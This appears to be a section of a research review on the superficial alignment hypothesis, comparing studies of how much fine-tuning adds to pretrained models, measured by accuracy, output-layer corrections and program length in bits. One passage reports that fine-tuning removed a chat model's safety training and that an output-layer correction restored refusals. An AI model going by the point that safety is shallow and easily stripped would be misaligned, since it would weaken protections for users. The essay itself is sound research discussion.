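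The same curves also show how much pretraining matters. With 1,000 mathematics examples, Llama-2-7B scored about 15%, Mistral-7B 33% and Llama-3-8B 48%. The examples were identical, so the differences come from the base models. Models that started ahead also stayed ahead as the number of examples grew.

To separate style from ability, Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself. On the mathematics test, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the task version 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from the original LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the task version's 0.24% of the time. So a judge that rewards a helpful manner can strongly prefer a much less accurate model. On the two-fact questions, the judge favoured the more accurate model, by 57%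 to 20%.

They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Errors in the required layout mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more. That fits the hypothesis for layout but counts against it for reasoning. They add that the number of wrong answers correlated very closely with the number of reasoning errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 in mathematics). This adds little evidence, because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem nearly always contains a reasoning error, and layout errors correlated with the total almost as well ($r^2$ of 0.93).

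Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that a model's knowledge comes entirely from pretraining and that a few examples can saturate its performance. Zhou and colleagues had written that the knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining and that a few examples can "sufficiently" tune the model. The rising curves refute the stricter version but not the original, because Zhou and colleagues didn't specify what the few examples would be sufficient for.

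### New facts after training in reasoning

The same study tested whether tuning can add knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. The direct question might be which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the two-step question who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version they had already tuned to answer two-step questions. They either trained each model on the events, using the direct questions as prompts, or put the relevant event in its prompt.

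| | Base model, direct | Base model, two-step | Reasoning-tuned, direct | Reasoning-tuned, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the events | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| After training on the events | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| With the event in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

They conclude that a model tuned for reasoning learns new knowledge better. The reasoning-tuned model's final scores are higher, but it also started higher. Training on the events raised its two-step score by 28 points and the base model's by 25, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions. The base model gained more on direct questions. The models had trained on these questions, so the direct scores measure memory for the training text.

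The results with the event in the prompt are more convincing. The reasoning-tuned model gained 44 points on two-step questions, while the base model gained 22. So training on older facts made the model better at using new information in the prompt, which means it learned something other than format or facts. The experiment also confirms that fine-tuning can add some new knowledge. That is compatible with the hypothesis, which is about where most of a model's knowledge comes from.

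### What a change to the output layer can do

Chen and colleagues approached the question from inside the network. At each position, a model's last internal layer produces a list of numbers $h$, and an output matrix $W$ turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary. They froze everything except this final step and trained a correction $\Delta W$:

$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

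The correction can change which token each internal state leads to, but not how the network computes that state from a given text. Chen and colleagues call what it can learn "superficial knowledge". They trained it to reproduce the token probabilities of the developer's tuned model, so that it would learn only what alignment had added to that model. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with LIMA tuning and the URIAL prompt for comparison.

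| | Base | URIAL prompt | Tuned on LIMA | Output layer only | Meta's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 3.7% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| True and informative answers | 34% | 41% | 42% | 66% | 68% |
| Fully harmful answers to harmful requests | 66% | 7% | 84% | 0% | 0% |

The output layer alone reproduced the chat version's safety score and nearly all of its truthfulness, but only about half of its gain in mathematics. It recovered 62% of the mathematics gain in the 13-billion-parameter Llama, 38% in Qwen and 25% in Mistral.

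For refusals, this suggests that the base model's internal states already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and that the chat version only needs to connect those states to different words. In a follow-up test that supports this, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's chat model in a way that removed its safety training, after which 96% of its answers to harmful requests were fully harmful. Adding a similar correction, which this time took the model's most probable tokens as input, reduced that to 8% and lowered a general knowledge score by only one point. A preference for refusing can therefore be a very shallow change to the model, even though it isn't a format.

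The mathematics errors show that correcting the output layer can't make the model calculate reliably. Asked for the total cost of donuts, cupcakes and cheesecakes, Llama with the corrected output layer worked out all three costs properly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. In another problem, about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the model set out its steps neatly but counted only three sprints in the week.

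Format and ability are also hard to separate. The uncorrected base model had answered the pastry problem by adding the three prices per dozen. The new opening, "To find the total cost", led the model to work through the items one by one, which is why it came so close to the right answer. When a model writes out its steps, each step becomes input for the next, so a change of format can raise accuracy without adding mathematical knowledge. This probably explains some of the rise from 3.7% to 14.0%.

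The comparison with LIMA is uneven because Chen and colleagues trained the correction on about 3,000 questions from the same four collections as the test questions, whereas LIMA's examples are general. The correction is also superficial only in its position in the network, since a change to the output layer isn't small. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and internal states of 4,096 numbers, so $\Delta W$ has 131 million entries.

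Other work suggests that position is a poor guide to what tuning teaches. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on whether a person or an AI had written a German text. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart well from the models' activations, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more AI-like. Post-training made these answers worse on average. However, it improved answers about whether negated statements are true. The right answer could already be read from the activations almost perfectly, but several base models did not use that information in their answers until they were post-trained.

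Laubrock traced the changes by joining the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. The weights responsible were in the early layers for authorship and in the middle layers for negated statements. In a separate experiment, adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. So a few thousand examples can change how a model uses information it already has. This agrees with the hypothesis about where the information comes from, but the change isn't one of format, and it begins well before the output layer.

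### Elicitation without the word superficial

Some critics accept much of the hypothesis and object mainly to its name. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the stages after pretraining extract and amplify useful behaviour that the base model already has. It compares this to a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a fixed chassis and engine and still makes the car much faster by improving everything around them. OLMoE's developers raised the small open model's average test score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

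On this view, the change is not superficial, because the gains are large and go well beyond style. The essay admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and recommends assuming that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. That assumption may be sensible for a developer choosing training data, but it is hard to test as a theory, because any skill that appears after tuning counts as one the model already had.

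*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between making behaviour that is already accessible to a model more likely and expanding what the model can reach. Supervised fine-tuning can do either, because good enough demonstrations may teach the model behaviour it would not have produced on its own. Researchers therefore need to measure in each case whether tuning elicits or creates capability, and several groups have tried to do so by counting bits.

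### Task complexity

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, replaces "knowledge" and "capability" with the length of a computer program. A task $T$ consists of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at a score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

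$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves school mathematics problems without a language model has to contain everything it needs, including enough English to read the question. If the program can also use a model with weights $\theta$, it may be much shorter. The complexity given the model is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

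where $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the weights. The difference between the two is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis claims that for many useful tasks the complexity is high without a pretrained model and low with one.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues turned the usual ways of adapting a model into programs whose length they could measure in bits:

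- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt with a few worked examples, and puts it before each question.
- **Data.** It contains compressed training examples. When it runs, it unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- **Adapters.** It contains the trained numbers of an adapter and attaches them to the model. At 16 bits per number, a rank-1 adapter for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 131,072 bits.

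The base model compresses the prompts and training data. The number of bits needed to store a token equals its loss, calculated with a base-2 logarithm, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Text to which the base model already assigns high probability therefore takes few bits to store.

They tested the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo3. For most experiments, they took each model from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before Olmo3's developers added instruction data. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. The 4,358-bit program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% is only about 545 bytes long. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

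Even these figures overstate the information added to the base model, because they include the Python script. The script that runs the base model alone takes 2,952 bits, so the program that reached 72.2% is only about 1,400 bits (176 bytes) longer. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of a typical photograph from an image dataset, reached 78.4%, a gain of about six points for a program about 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%.

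Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, compressed training data among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. Three familiar arguments for the hypothesis, based on clever prompts, few examples and few parameters, can be compared by program length because each relies on a way of finding a short program.

Other researchers have adapted models with even smaller updates. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters (26 bytes). They used reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000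 times as large to reach the same performance. The size of the update needed therefore depends on the training method as well as on what the model lacks.

### Top scores take much longer programs

The short programs reach good scores but not the best ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also looked for the highest score they could get from each pretrained model and how long a program they needed to reach it.

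| Pretrained model and task | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, school mathematics | 67.6% | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) |
| Olmo3-7B, checkable instructions | 68.5% | 25 million bits (3 megabytes) |
| SmolLM3, school mathematics | 58.4% | 50 billion bits (6 gigabytes) |

SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters, which take up about 48 billion bits at 16 bits each. The program in the last row is therefore about as long as a complete new set of weights. A change that needs a program that long isn't superficial, but a much shorter program might exist that the researchers didn't find.

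Pretraining was still essential. With randomly initialised weights, the best program for Olmo3-7B solved 1.1% of the mathematics problems, however long they made it.

They then repeated the search on the developers' finished models. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) now hardly improved scores, so the length needed for a top score had fallen by a factor of hundreds or more. The top scores also rose, with SmolLM3's going from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on checkable instructions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the shorter programs as a sign that post-training makes what the model learned in pretraining easier to access.

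That interpretation goes further than the result. Write $\theta'$ for the weights after post-training, and $K(\theta' \mid \theta)$ for the length of the shortest program that turns the old weights into the new ones. Then, apart from a small constant,

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le C(T_\delta \mid \theta') + K(\theta' \mid \theta)$$

because one way to solve the task with the old model is to convert it into the new one first. If post-training puts the necessary information into the weights, the program no longer has to carry it. This would happen whether the information was a reminder of something the model already knew or a skill it had never met. A model that had just learned an invented language from a large textbook would show the same fall in program length for translating it.

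The amount of post-training also matters here. SmolLM3's developers used 37.5 billion different tokens, about 50,000 times as much text as LIMA. Their data included questions made from the GSM8K training set and instructions like those in the other test. The Olmo3 developers' data also included training material for both tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that such material could explain part of the fall in program length. To check, they added translation and a test of logical relations between sentences, but the scores and lengths they quote for post-trained models all come from the two affected tests.

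### Replies to the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues by including the target score in the definition. A few examples can bring a model to a high score even if a still higher score takes vastly more information. They would therefore expect scores to keep rising with more examples. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program the size of a photograph, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the same reply to Lambert, who they think also reads the hypothesis as a claim about saturation.

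The reply refutes that reading, but a developer who wants to know whether a thousand examples are enough now learns only that the answer depends on the score required.

They argue, against Chen and colleagues, that there is no reason to call knowledge superficial only when the output layer can express it. When they trained just the output layer of Olmo3-7B on mathematics, the resulting program was long and had low accuracy, far lower than that of other programs of similar or shorter length. This is a good objection to using the output layer as the boundary of superficial knowledge. It doesn't undermine Chen and colleagues' measurements, though, including the finding that refusing harmful requests needs much less change inside the network than mathematics does.

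They use the same reasoning against an estimate that appears to favour the hypothesis. Other researchers had compressed the change from fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter, which for SmolLM3 would still be 3 billion bits. Sending the whole compressed mathematics dataset and repeating the training would take about 30 million bits, a hundredth as many.

### How far to trust the lengths

Every length they report is an upper bound, because researchers can only measure the programs they find, and nobody can compute the shortest possible program in general. Finding a short program proves that a task's complexity is low, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the complexity is high. The method can therefore confirm the hypothesis for a task much more easily than it can refute it.

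The other half of the definition, the complexity without a model, is even harder to estimate. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't estimate it and say that the tasks they chose plausibly have high complexity. The complexity can't be much more than the size of the weights plus the adaptation, about 14 gigabytes for Olmo3-7B, because a program could include both. It could be far lower, since a program that only solves school mathematics doesn't need all the information in a language model. It is reasonable to assume that the complexity is high, but nobody has measured how much information these models contain about the tasks.

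The lengths also leave out library code. The 4,358-bit (545-byte) program can use Python and software for running and training language models, which are much longer than the program but don't count toward its length. In theory, changing which tools are excluded shifts every length by at most a constant. But a constant of a few million bits, though negligible next to a gigabyte, would far exceed 545 bytes. The researchers concede that someone could cheat by hiding an entire solution in a library, but say they didn't. Since the libraries contain nothing specific to the tasks, the comparisons between programs are fair, but 545 bytes isn't an absolute measure.

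The size of a short program doesn't include the search for it either. The search for the mathematics programs used a training set of 395,000 examples. An adaptation that fits into a few hundred bytes may still take a lot of data to find.

Finally, a program's length measures how much it adds to a model, and a short program can change format, preferences or knowledge. For example, very few bits are enough to make a model refuse instead of comply, or to give it one new telephone number. So even a perfect measurement of task complexity wouldn't establish that tuning teaches only format.

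### Could any result refute it?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the hypothesis as a claim about "relatively small" programs and "relatively high" scores. They see no principled way to choose the two thresholds, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score. The same measurements can therefore support or contradict the hypothesis, depending on the thresholds. If programs of up to 5 megabytes count as small, the hypothesis holds for Olmo3-7B on both mathematics and instructions at the best scores they found. It fails on both if the limit is 12 kilobytes, because programs of that length scored far below the best. The claim also covers "many" tasks, so failure on one or two wouldn't refute it.

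Someone could make the claim testable by naming a task, a score and a maximum length before running the experiment. The measured lengths are upper bounds, so a failure would not be proof, but repeated failures by people trying hard would be good evidence.

A different approach avoids absolute thresholds by comparing what a model absorbs when it already has an ability with what it absorbs when it doesn't. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure for this:

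$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model first trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum is the number of bits of generally useful information the model learned from the data.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples and end with a loss of 2 bits per example. The first only has to learn the layout, so its loss might be 20 bits on each of the first ten examples and 2 bits from then on, which gives an EDL of 180 bits. The second has to learn a skill, and its loss falls steadily from 20 bits to 2 over the whole set, which gives an EDL of about 9,000 bits. The second model has absorbed 50 times as much information. Donoway and colleagues show with simple models that learning a format produces a brief early drop in loss, separate from the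 slower fall as a model acquires a capability.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to real language models on tasks that include arithmetic, science questions and instruction following. Drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough to draw it out. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

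The hypothesis that instruction tuning only elicits existing abilities would be false if a base model absorbed as much information from a set of instruction examples as a model that has to learn the abilities from scratch. Testing this requires a second model known to lack the abilities, which is easy to arrange for arithmetic but much harder for something as broad as being a helpful assistant.
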